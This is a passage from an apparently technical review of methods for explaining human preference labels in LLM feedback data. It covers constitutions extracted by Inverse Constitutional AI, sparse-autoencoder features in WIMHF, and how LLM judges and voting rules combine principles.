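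Even the list rule explains only a small share of the labels. A judge who followed it wherever it applied and tossed a coin elsewhere would reproduce 55.6% of the Chatbot Arena labels and 52.9% of the AlpacaEval labels. A developer also cannot add up the strengths of different rules, because the length and list rules account for many of the same votes. Formatting features overlap in the same way when an analyst fits each one alone.

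A principle's wording also only loosely indicates how the language model applied it. The rule about overly lengthy answers applied to 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs, but it is unlikely that that many contained an overly lengthy answer. GPT-4o-mini probably just picked the longer one. The testing prompt encourages this with its instruction to vote on every rule "even if you are unsure". A developer who read that Arena's voters like answers that lack brevity would therefore think worse of the voters than the data justify.

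*Feedback Forensics* shows a similar problem. In its Arena data, the strength was 0.16 for being more verbose and −0.09 for being more concise. The two figures would have been equal in size if the language model had treated these traits as opposites. More structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness.

The toolkit can also measure how models differ. It replaces the human label with one that always picks a chosen model's answer, then recalculates the strength of each trait. A high strength now means that the model's answers show the trait more than its opponents' answers do. Comparing the two sets of strengths suggests possible reasons for a model's lead but doesn't establish them, because a rule can match people's choices without having guided them.

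Findeis and colleagues warn that a list without harmful rules does not prove the data are free of bias. Social and cultural biases, such as those about gender, may affect few pairs and have other possible explanations. The algorithm might never propose a rule that describes such a bias, and if it did, the 10% threshold would often remove the rule.

### What a short list leaves out

Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" compression of the labels. Clifford and colleagues later reran the algorithm on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six language model setups, including GPT-5.4-mini, and allowed 30 principles per constitution. On new pairs, an LLM judge with these constitutions reproduced 64.5% of the labels on average. Some of the remaining 35.5% is due to annotators making mistakes and having different tastes. Even the experts who checked Arena's votes sometimes disagreed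 with each other.

Small samples make the lists unreliable as well as incomplete. The best constitution for the original AlpacaEval labels was derived from 65 pairs, and its first principle favors answers with redundant information. In the search for biases, GPT-4o-mini applied a nearly identical rule to all 648 pairs. The rule covered only about 47 of them and was right on 44.7% of those, no better than chance. Part of the discrepancy may be due to the use of a different language model to apply the rule, but a developer who had read only the constitution might have tried to remove a bias that was hardly there.

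A reward model has no such limit on length, and Findeis and colleagues concede that it may be the better choice when accuracy matters most. Which method predicts preferences better depends on the amount of data. When they fine-tuned PairRM, a small reward model, on the 324 reversed AlpacaEval labels, it reproduced 50% of the test labels, compared with 61% for the constitution. With tens of thousands of labels, a reward model can beat a strong judge. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best ones matched 78% of human preferences on new pairs, compared with 73% for the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That judge wasn't given a constitution extracted from the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much a list of principles would have helped.

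Better principles might close such a gap, or some of what people respond to might be impossible to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much cannot be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts and records of how people received them, such as software changes that a project accepted or rejected, papers that won prizes and stories that readers voted for. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared a model that learned from the texts with one that saw only each text's scores on written criteria. They call the difference between the two models the articulability gap.

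The obvious objection is that someone might still find the missing criteria. Spangher and colleagues therefore used four different methods to propose criteria, one of which trains a sparse autoencoder, and then estimated how much the undiscovered ones could add. The estimate borrows from ecology, where researchers judge the size of an animal population by how often they catch the same animals again. Let G be the accuracy gained from the last round of proposals, and μ the share of proposals in that round that nobody had made before. If each further round adds μ times as much as the one before, all future rounds together add

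Gμ + Gμ² + Gμ³ + … = G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round added half a point and 20% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria would add about 0.13 points. The researchers also include an allowance for rare but valuable criteria that turn up late.

By one estimate, written criteria can capture at least 85% of preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The share they missed tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment. Human annotators linked these gaps to work that was novel, surprising or clearly written, qualities that are easier to recognize than to define.

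These figures are encouraging for written rules, but they describe a best case. Spangher and colleagues trained a network to combine the scores on many criteria, whereas a constitution is a few sentences whose interpretation is left to an LLM judge. Their data also come from editors, reviewers and readers, and the reasons for votes between chatbot answers may be easier or harder to put into words. They don't claim that the gap consists entirely of unspoken knowledge, only that they have ruled out several other explanations for it.

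### Proposing better reasons

Filtering can only choose among the rules that the first step proposed, so several researchers have tried to improve the proposals. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) found that the original algorithm produced rules as narrow as one about the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Henneking and Beger asked the language model for more general rules and replaced the random pick from each cluster with the rule closest to the cluster's center. In a second version, they also grouped response pairs by how the two answers differed in content, style and sentiment before asking for rules.

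The benefit depended on how clear the preferences were. On pairs whose two answers had very different quality ratings, the second version raised reconstruction accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2%. Showing the ratings to the model that proposed the rules, without the grouping, gave 76.8%. Records of how strongly an annotator preferred an answer may therefore help explain the choice, although developers usually discard them. On ordinary pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the two answers are often much alike, accuracy rose only from 60.7% to 60.8%. A constitution of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same pairs, so the extracted principles contributed only about four points. Clifford and colleagues had a language model rewrite mediocre principles after seeing where they had failed, which raised their average of 64.5% by one point.

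Better prompts don't solve the more basic problem that one label fits many reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer, says that it doesn't understand the two invented words and asks what they mean. The annotator chose the longer one. A language model given only the label might infer that the annotator wanted more detail, but the annotator had explained in writing that the first answer seemed snarky and dismissive.

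Bell and colleagues therefore have the language model derive principles from annotators' written reasons, and add others from people's general statements about how AI should behave. Of 51 people shown the resulting constitution and one from the original algorithm, 41 preferred the new one for personal use. This doesn't show that the new constitution describes the labels better. Many participants said they liked its attention to safety, ethics and fairness, which the general statements mention much more often than the annotators' reasons do. Another 50 people rated single principles from both lists and showed no clear preference for either source. The method also requires written reasons, which most preference datasets lack.

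In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) look for competing reasons without asking the annotators. They argue that a single explanation of each choice misses much of what goes into a complex judgment. They stage a structured debate between several personas about each response pair, collect the rationales, and derive principles from them. They then use the principles to predict choices, with either an LLM judge or a decision tree, which is a fixed series of questions.

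They tested the method on creative work, where a choice is likely to involve several criteria. The two benchmarks were LitBench and MuCE-Pref, which appears to come from the collection of more than 200,000 human responses to creativity tests, with ratings, introduced in *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025). On average across tasks, Democratic ICAI predicted preferences better than earlier methods based on principles, and better than asking a language model to deliberate before choosing. LLM annotators also preferred its constitutions.

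The improvement in prediction is the more important result, because a language model may rate a constitution highly for being well written. The improvement suggests the debates turn up considerations a single explanation misses. But the personas are simulated. In the flurk case, one might complain about the first answer's tone while another praised the second answer's detail, and both reasons would fit the label. Testing the two rules on other pairs could show which one predicts more choices, but not which one this annotator had in mind.

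## The view that the data should supply the features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that first uses an algorithm to find how the two answers in a response pair tend to differ, without using the preference labels. It then checks which of those differences go with winning. Simulated debates and the simpler prompts before them, by contrast, are used to guess at the reasons for a choice that has already been made.

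They mainly argue that a list of features drawn up in advance can only test what someone already suspected. Arena's style control has four text features, and even the 29 properties that Li and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rate were ones the researchers had thought of. Human feedback also has quirks that nobody would think to list. In one dataset, annotators tended to reject answers that emphasized environmental sustainability. Asking a language model why one answer was preferred avoids a fixed list, but Movva and colleagues found that the resulting principles tend to be general and to miss specific preferences like this one.

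### From response pairs to named features

The first step uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives

d = e_A − e_B

Much of what the answers share, such as their topic, cancels out in d. A sparse autoencoder then re-expresses d as 32 features, of which about four are active for an average pair. SARM, the reward model built from such features, has 65,536, but Movva and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt differ in only a few ways. Adding features mostly produced near-duplicates and didn't improve predictions. The choice of 32 is still partly subjective. On one dataset, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, accurately named ones from 24 to 72, so the shorter list omits some of the ways answers can differ.

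Each feature has a sign that shows which answer has the property. Suppose answer A has headings, and answer B is a plain paragraph that ends with a clarifying question. The feature for headings might be +0.8, the one for clarifying questions might be −0.5, and the other thirty might be zero. Many autoencoders don't allow negative values, so a zero for headings could mean either that neither answer has them or that only B does. In practice, such autoencoders learned two features for the same property, one for each answer.

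Next, GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which it is strongly active and describing the difference between the answers in a short phrase. The researchers repeat this with other pairs to get five candidate names. To test a name, GPT-5-mini reads 300 new pairs and picks the answer in each that fits the name better, or neither. The researchers keep the name for which GPT-5-mini's verdicts correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance.

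On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. Only 4.9 passed when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied the method to choices made by three LLM judges and similarly found 18 nameable features with the autoencoder and 4 with PCA.

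A name can pass this test and still describe its feature only roughly. The correlation between names and features averaged only 0.33. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because the verdict has three possible values while a feature can be active to any degree. But a short phrase also rarely captures everything that activates a feature, so Movva and colleagues recommend treating the names as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

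The preference labels come in only at the last step. For each feature z_j, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

log-odds that A wins = α + β_j z_j + γℓ

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, so β_j measures how the feature is associated with winning when length is held fixed. Each fit has only one feature besides length, so, as with the French votes, that feature's estimate includes some of the effect of other features that tend to accompany it.

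### What a dataset can measure

The naming steps need no labels, so a developer can run them before paying anyone to choose between answers. They show the dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ. Its expressed preferences are the differences that also predict the labels. If both answers to every prompt are secular, no number of votes will show whether people would have preferred a religious one.

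Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. Their survey of 15,000 people in five countries found that many preferred traditional answers. They also gave everyday prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the values in the answers. At least one of four answers expressed traditional values only 15% of the time when a model wrote them independently, but 60% of the time when it wrote them together with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons.

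PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, used the first approach. Up to four models from a pool of 21 independently answered each person's opening message (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

Movva and colleagues found that the features in PRISM mostly concern whether and how a model engages with the prompt, such as whether it gives information about abortion, offers an opinion or mentions that it is an AI. They found that the features in Community Alignment mostly concern content, such as whether the answer recommends luxury or budget options, or whether it suggests practical steps or a change of mindset. PRISM would therefore reveal little about whether people prefer luxury or budget recommendations, even though its answers came from many more models.

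How the answers were generated is probably the main reason, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Participants in both were invited to talk about their values, but those in PRISM were also asked to have two conversations on controversial subjects, where models may be more likely to decline to answer. The models in PRISM were also told to keep their answers to 50 words, which leaves less room for differences in content.

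A measurable difference between answers doesn't have to matter to annotators. In Community Alignment, 14% of pairs differed in whether the answer advocated minimalist, budget-friendly choices, but this had no effect on the win rate.

### What annotators favored

The table shows some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The Reddit data are pairs of comments, and the comment with many more upvotes counts as the winner.

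| Dataset | The answer… | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
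| Community Alignment | gives direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The change in win rate compares pairs in which answer A has more of the feature with pairs in which answer B does, so it is twice the feature's effect relative to an even contest. On Arena, an answer that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time against one of the same length that doesn't. That is 31 points below the other answer's 65.5%, but only 15.5 points below an even contest. By the same calculation, an answer with more Markdown formatting wins about 59.5% of the time.

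Refusals have the largest effect on Arena, but formatting accounts for more votes because it differs in more pairs. Multiplying each effect by the share of pairs in which the feature differs gives 0.086 for formatting and −0.050 for refusals. This product is roughly the same quantity as the strength of a principle.

The effect on a leaderboard also depends on how often each model refuses. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, but one refuses in 10% of battles while the other answers. The model that refuses would win 34.5% of those battles and half of the rest, or 48.5% overall. That loss of 1.5 points is roughly half of Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the seventh-ranked model in November 2026.

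Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was most active. Usually one answer had declined a toxic or sexual request and the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The dislike of refusals is therefore partly a preference for unsafe content, which a developer might not want to reward. Refusals are usually also noncommittal, so the first two rows of the table probably count many of the same votes. The researchers did check sexual roleplay for this kind of overlap, and its effect stayed the same when they left out every pair in which either answer refused.

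This finding was less surprising than the case for WIMHF might suggest. Arena's log already marked refusals, and Li and colleagues had found that voters dislike answers that admit limits. Anyone who suspected that refusals mattered could have added them to a regression, but WIMHF put them at the top of the list without needing a prior hypothesis.

### The same feature in different datasets

Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so the features from one dataset don't match those from another. To compare preferences between datasets, they picked 12 general features and had GPT-5-mini judge, for 10,000 pairs of answers per dataset, which answer showed each feature more strongly.

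Annotators in all the datasets tended to favor direct answers and structured formatting. Other preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favored an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the most negative effect of any of the 12 features. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked them.

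These conflicts can arise even when people agree. Someone might upvote a joke on Reddit but reject it from a chatbot they had asked for advice. Some of HH-RLHF's labels record which answer was less harmful, whereas Arena's voters apply whatever standard they like. Developers often combine such datasets to train one reward model, which learns from some labels that favor jokes and others that penalize them. Such a model may mix the two standards, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found when they trained one on helpfulness and harmlessness together.

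When language models label the preferences, the labels also reflect the models' own standards. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three LLM judges with human annotators on 27,734 response pairs. All three judges favored answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to favor answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also about six points less favorable than people to answers that fulfilled inappropriate or harmful requests.

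### Differences between annotators

Community Alignment records who made each choice, and the median annotator made 67. Movva and colleagues could therefore check whether a feature matters equally to everyone. They gave each annotator a their own coefficient, β_a, and assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve:

β_a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

The average, β, shows what annotators prefer overall, and the standard deviation, τ, shows how much they differ. For paragraphs instead of lists, β was −0.37 and τ was 0.42. An indifferent annotator has a coefficient of zero, which is 0.37 / 0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the average. About 19% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Movva and colleagues report 18%, presumably because they used unrounded figures.

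So nearly one annotator in five probably prefers paragraphs, even though paragraphs lower the win rate more than any other feature in the dataset. The researchers estimated this share from the shape of the curve. They also fitted this one coefficient separately for each of the most active annotators, using up to 16 of each annotator's conversations. This improved predictions of the same annotators' other choices by up to 1.1% in AUC, a measure of accuracy explained below. The gain is small, but it came from adjusting a single coefficient.

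Annotators differed much less on most other features. The second-largest τ was 0.22, and for whether an answer discusses food it was only 0.07. A single coefficient per feature is therefore a reasonable summary of many of these preferences, but for lists it hides a minority who don't want them, and a developer who saw only the average might conclude that everyone does.

### How much the features predict

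Movva and colleagues tested how well the features explain the labels by using all 32 to predict the winner and comparing the result with a reward model they had fine-tuned on the same data. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that answer A won than to a random pair that answer A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so they improved on guessing by 0.172 and 0.266. The first improvement is 65% of the second. Movva and colleagues report 67% because they calculated this ratio for each of the five datasets and then averaged the results. The table also includes a linear fit to all 1,536 numbers of the embedding difference.

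| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

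The full embedding achieves 77% of the reward model's improvement on average. So about 10 of the missing 33 points are lost when the autoencoder compresses the embedding into 32 features. The other 23 are missing because the reward model can use something that a linear fit to the embeddings can't.

The features probably fall short of a reward model partly because WIMHF compares answers without using the prompt. Each feature has the same coefficient for every prompt, so a refusal counts the same whether the user asked for help with a burglary or a birthday speech. Movva and colleagues suggest that answers often reveal what the prompt asked for, and adding the prompt to the embeddings raised the average AUC by less than 0.01. But in HH-RLHF, where the features do worst, letting the effect of an answer depend on the prompt raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. That dataset mixes labels for helpfulness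 with labels for harmlessness, and a reward model given the prompt may be able to infer which standard applies.

Wedgwood and colleagues found a larger gap with LLM judges. The 32 features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, while a neural network that used embeddings of the prompt and both answers reached 0.81 to 0.84. They attribute the gap to nonlinear effects, meaning that features also matter in combination, but their comparison can't separate these effects from the benefit of seeing the prompt. It does show a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability, because when they extracted 32 features from inside the neural network, at most six had names that passed the test.

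Correctness probably also accounts for some of the missing third. An embedding captures what a text is about and how it sounds, but two answers that give different dates for the same event may have almost identical embeddings. This is why Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, before the analysis. In the earlier example, model A won 280 decisive battles either because B made factual errors or because A used headings. WIMHF would probably detect the headings but could easily miss the errors.

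The 67% was also obtained with the features' numerical values, not their names. Someone with only the names would have to judge how strongly each feature applied to a new pair, and would probably predict less well. A constitution's reconstruction accuracy is a stricter test in this respect, because the LLM judge gets only the words.

The choice of embedding model could affect which features appear. Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and matched each feature to the most similar one in the new list. Most of the matches they give as examples are close, such as two features for refusing to help with harmful acts. But the match for a feature about not giving instructions for a harmful or rude action was a feature about brief answers that lack specifics. Because every feature gets a match, however poor, the comparison doesn't show how many features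 would reappear.

### Compared with asking for reasons

Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. With length held fixed, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features had a statistically significant association with the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both methods' lists into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant. WIMHF found just over 1.5 times as many preferences by either count, but in the joint regression for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, 8 principles were significant and only 4 features were.

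None of the principles for Arena mentioned Markdown formatting or the preference for unsafe answers. They were more like "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". Clifford and colleagues also found that the original algorithm tends to produce principles so narrow they rarely apply or so broad their meaning is unclear.

But the comparison may overstate WIMHF's advantage. The autoencoder gives WIMHF's features numerical values, while a language model has to judge which answer fits each principle, and this step adds errors. The researchers also limited each method to ten entries. When Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, one about numbered lists had one of the larger effects on Arena. Prompting can therefore find formatting preferences if someone asks for enough candidates. The joint regression also suggests that the methods complement each other, since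 each found preferences that the other missed.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) provide evidence on both sides in *From Weights to Words*. They had a language model list reasons for choosing each of two options, condensed the reasons into a few dimensions such as conciseness and emotional resonance, and located each dimension in the embeddings. For answers by language models, 15 of these dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between answers, while the best possible set of 15 would have covered about 43%. The reasons a language model lists in advance therefore leave out most of the ways answers differ, as Movva and colleagues would expect.

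But annotators may not care about most of those differences. Wojtowicz and colleagues also asked about 900 people to choose between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. The dimensions covered about half as much of the variation in these items as the best possible set of the same size, yet predicted people's choices at least as well. They didn't run this test on chatbot answers, where the dimensions covered the least variation.

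## Whether a list of rules determines a decision

Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify which principle prevails when two conflict. For example, a developer might learn from a constitution that annotators favor caveats, numbered lists and a friendly tone, but still couldn't tell which answer the annotators would choose if one had a caveat and the other was friendlier.

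They divide the process into three roles. A language model called the discoverer proposes principles, a second model votes on each response pair according to each principle, and an executor makes the final choice. The executor can be a formula that combines the votes or, as in the original algorithm, an LLM judge that reads the principles and both responses itself. The judge has to pick the response that is "better overall" based on the principles, with no guidance on how to weigh them. Where the principles don't settle the choice, the judge can use its own preferences, so reconstruction accuracy measures the constitution and the judge together.

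Suppose answer A explains a tax law in a plain paragraph with an important caveat, and answer B is a friendly numbered list that omits the caveat. On earlier pairs, the rule favoring important caveats matched the annotators' choice 70% of the time, the rule favoring lists 62%, and the rule favoring a friendly tone 58%. In a priority vote, the applicable rule with the highest accuracy decides, so A wins. In a majority vote, B wins two to one.

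A statistician might weight the votes instead. If the three rules made their mistakes independently, the best weight for each would be the log-odds that it is right. The caveat rule would have a weight of 0.85, and the other two would have weights of 0.49 and 0.32, which add up to 0.81, so A would narrowly win. If the tone rule had been right 60% of the time, B would win. The wording of the three rules gives no reason to choose one of these procedures over the others.

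### How often principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this problem occurs. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, to response pairs from two safety datasets. A pair counted as consensus if every principle that applied favored the same response, as conflict if at least two favored different responses, and as indifference if none applied. About 15% to 20% of pairs were conflicts.

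The share depends on the list. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but probably creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific can have the opposite effects.

They also estimated which principles prevail. For each pair of principles, they counted how often the label sided with one over the other when the two conflicted, then gave each principle a weight, w, such that

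P(label sides with c over c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of language models. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty had the highest weights, and being helpful or obedient had some of the lowest. But no principle won all its conflicts, so a strict order of priority would get some labels wrong.

Which principles prevailed also depended on who was judging, even when the list was the same. GPT-4o ranked 35% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labels, compared with 53% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14% for a reward model trained on those labels.

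Even when all the principles that applied agreed, 28.9% of human labels on the harmlessness data went against them. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, but the annotators may have been following a principle that wasn't on the list, which came from another project. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles.

### What changes with the executor

Clifford and colleagues tested the effect of the executor directly by rerunning the original algorithm on three datasets with six language models, 18 combinations in all. Each combination had 520 or 800 training pairs and 128 or 400 new pairs. They built a constitution of 30 principles from a larger pool, each time adding the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training labels.

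They then gave the same principles to five executors: the LLM judge, majority vote, priority vote, a decision tree that branches on the votes, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. The table shows average results on new pairs. The refined principles come from ICAI+, a modified version of the algorithm.

| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with LLM judge, original | Agreement with LLM judge, refined |
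|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them must be right about each such pair, so the judge's 3.8-point lead in accuracy means that 15.2% of all pairs were ones only the judge got right, and 11.4% were ones only the majority vote got right. The judge was therefore right on just 57% of the disputed pairs, and on 52% with the refined principles. Switching from the majority vote to the judge changes many decisions but makes only slightly more of them right.

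Missing priorities don't explain all of this disagreement. The judge reads the answers again, and its template includes the user's prompt, while the published voting template has fields only for the two answers and the rules. Majority vote and priority vote are easier to compare because they use the same votes. They agreed on 83.4% of pairs with the original principles and 85.7% with the refined ones, so changing only how the votes are combined reversed about one decision in six.

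The original principles also put majority vote at a disadvantage. On average, each applied to only about 17% of new pairs, so a list of 30 produced about five votes per pair. When the votes tied, the program chose answer A. In one AlpacaEval constitution, half the principles applied to at most about two of the 520 training pairs, and a principle that applies so rarely can easily match the label every time by luck. Majority vote reproduced 69.5% of the training labels but only 60.7% of the new ones, whereas the judge's agreement with the labels fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%.

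### How refinement works

ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled training pairs. It drops a principle early if it applies to too few pairs (under 2% or 4%, depending on the set-up) or if its accuracy is too low, usually below 55%. If the accuracy is between 55% and about 65%, ICAI+ gives a language model examples where the principle succeeded and failed, and the model rewrites the principle to correct the failures. The new version goes back into the pool for testing. This continues until 50 principles have passed, and the researchers then choose 30 of them as before.

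One original principle favors "more specific hashtags". A refined one favors concrete details about features, "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". That exception establishes in advance when brevity should prevail over detail. But the model that votes may have to guess whether the user asked for brevity, unless the text of the answers includes the prompt. Other exceptions add little. For example, one refined rule favors accurate, actionable instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case accuracy comes first.

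Refinement raised average coverage on new pairs from about 17% to about 50%, or some 15 votes per pair. This improved the accuracy of majority vote more than that of the judge. Clifford and colleagues conclude that the judge had been compensating for weak principles by using its own criteria. The results fit this, although majority vote would also have gained from having more votes to count. It would help to know how the same judges perform without a constitution, since in Findeis and colleagues' test GPT-4o reproduced the original AlpacaEval labels slightly better without one.

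*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, and found that the method of combining judgments makes little difference to accuracy. With the criteria and judgments fixed, four ways of weighting and grouping the scores gave accuracies of 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

This doesn't contradict Clifford and colleagues, because executors with similar accuracy can still make different choices. With refined principles, the LLM judge and majority vote differ by less than a point in accuracy but disagree on more than a fifth of pairs. A developer who only wants a good total score can accept that disagreement, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know why a particular answer won, because the reason may change with the executor.

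Publishing weights along with the rules would help, but the stated weights may not reflect how much each criterion affects the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally to the total. Suppose an LLM judge gives answers 0.9 if they meet the caveat criterion and 0.1 if they don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the tone criterion. Meeting the caveat criterion then raises the total by 0.8, while meeting the tone criterion raises it by only 0.2, even though the two have equal weights.

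Some of what an LLM judge adds to a list of rules may be good judgment, even if it can't be traced to the list, and that is a reason to keep the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that on tasks where completeness matters, judges that read a whole detailed rubric did better than judges that checked one criterion at a time. Checking criteria separately can make it harder to notice what an answer has left out.

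### Why a short flowchart can't count votes

A developer might want to replace the judge with a decision tree, since anyone can follow its questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. In the tax example, a tree for majority vote would check the caveat rule and the list rule, stop if they agree, and otherwise check the tone rule. This tree has only six leaves, but Clifford and colleagues prove that such trees become enormous as the list of rules grows.

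Suppose there are d principles, where d is an odd number, and each votes for A or B. A path through the tree can end in A only after (d + 1)/2 principles have voted for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could still give B a majority. That leaves at most (d − 1)/2 votes unchecked, so one leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations of votes. A has the majority in half of all the combinations, which is 2^(d−1). The number of leaves that end in A is therefore at least

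2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

For 31 principles this is 2^15, or 32,768 leaves. The true number is much larger, about 601 million for a tree that stops as soon as either side has 16 votes. A priority vote over 31 principles needs only 2d + 1 = 63 leaves, even if some principles don't apply, because the tree goes down the list and stops at the first principle that applies.

Majority vote is still easy to describe, since it only requires counting votes. The lemma shows only that a flowchart short enough to read can't exactly reproduce a majority vote over a long list. A small tree will tend to rely on a few principles in a fixed order instead. The trees that Clifford and colleagues fitted agreed with priority vote on 83.6% of pairs with the original principles and 95.5% with the refined ones. A clear order of priority in such a tree may therefore come from the limit on the tree's size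 rather than from the annotators.

Counting votes has a different drawback, because the weight of a preference depends on how many ways the discoverer found to phrase it. If five of the 30 principles are versions of "give more detail", detail gets up to five votes. Clifford and colleagues' selection method reduces this problem by favoring principles that correct each other's mistakes.

### The same rule read by different models

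A model casts the votes that an executor combines, and different models may interpret the same principle differently. To measure this, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of their six language models and had all six models apply all 60. They did this separately for original and refined principles. The table shows how often two models agreed on whether a principle applied and, when both marked it as applicable, on which answer it favored.

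| Comparison | Whether the principle applies | Which answer it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, repeated runs | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Different models, original principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, refined principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |

Clifford and colleagues report 73.0% for the original principles in their introduction, but their detailed results for the 15 model pairs average 72.2%. The 73.0% figure is for the refined principles.

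Two models that voted at random would agree half the time, so 72.2% is not very high. Part of the disagreement arises because a single model doesn't always agree with itself. Differences between models account for about eight points. Much of that comes from the smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with the others only 66% of the time, while the other five agreed with each other on 75% of votes. Refinement had brought the executors closer together, but it hardly improved agreement between models.

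Findeis and colleagues earlier found a more hopeful result. Two Claude models used a constitution written with GPT-4o to reproduce new labels well, though not as well as GPT-4o did. But they tested only one constitution, for the reversed AlpacaEval labels, and a judge can reproduce many of those labels by favoring worse answers. Models may therefore agree more on a constitution's overall direction than on its individual principles.

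The models also proposed different principles from the same data. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new labels, respectively. DeepSeek's list includes rules about relationships and showing an understanding of the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's includes rules about inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. A developer's account of what PRISM's annotators wanted would therefore depend on which model wrote the list.

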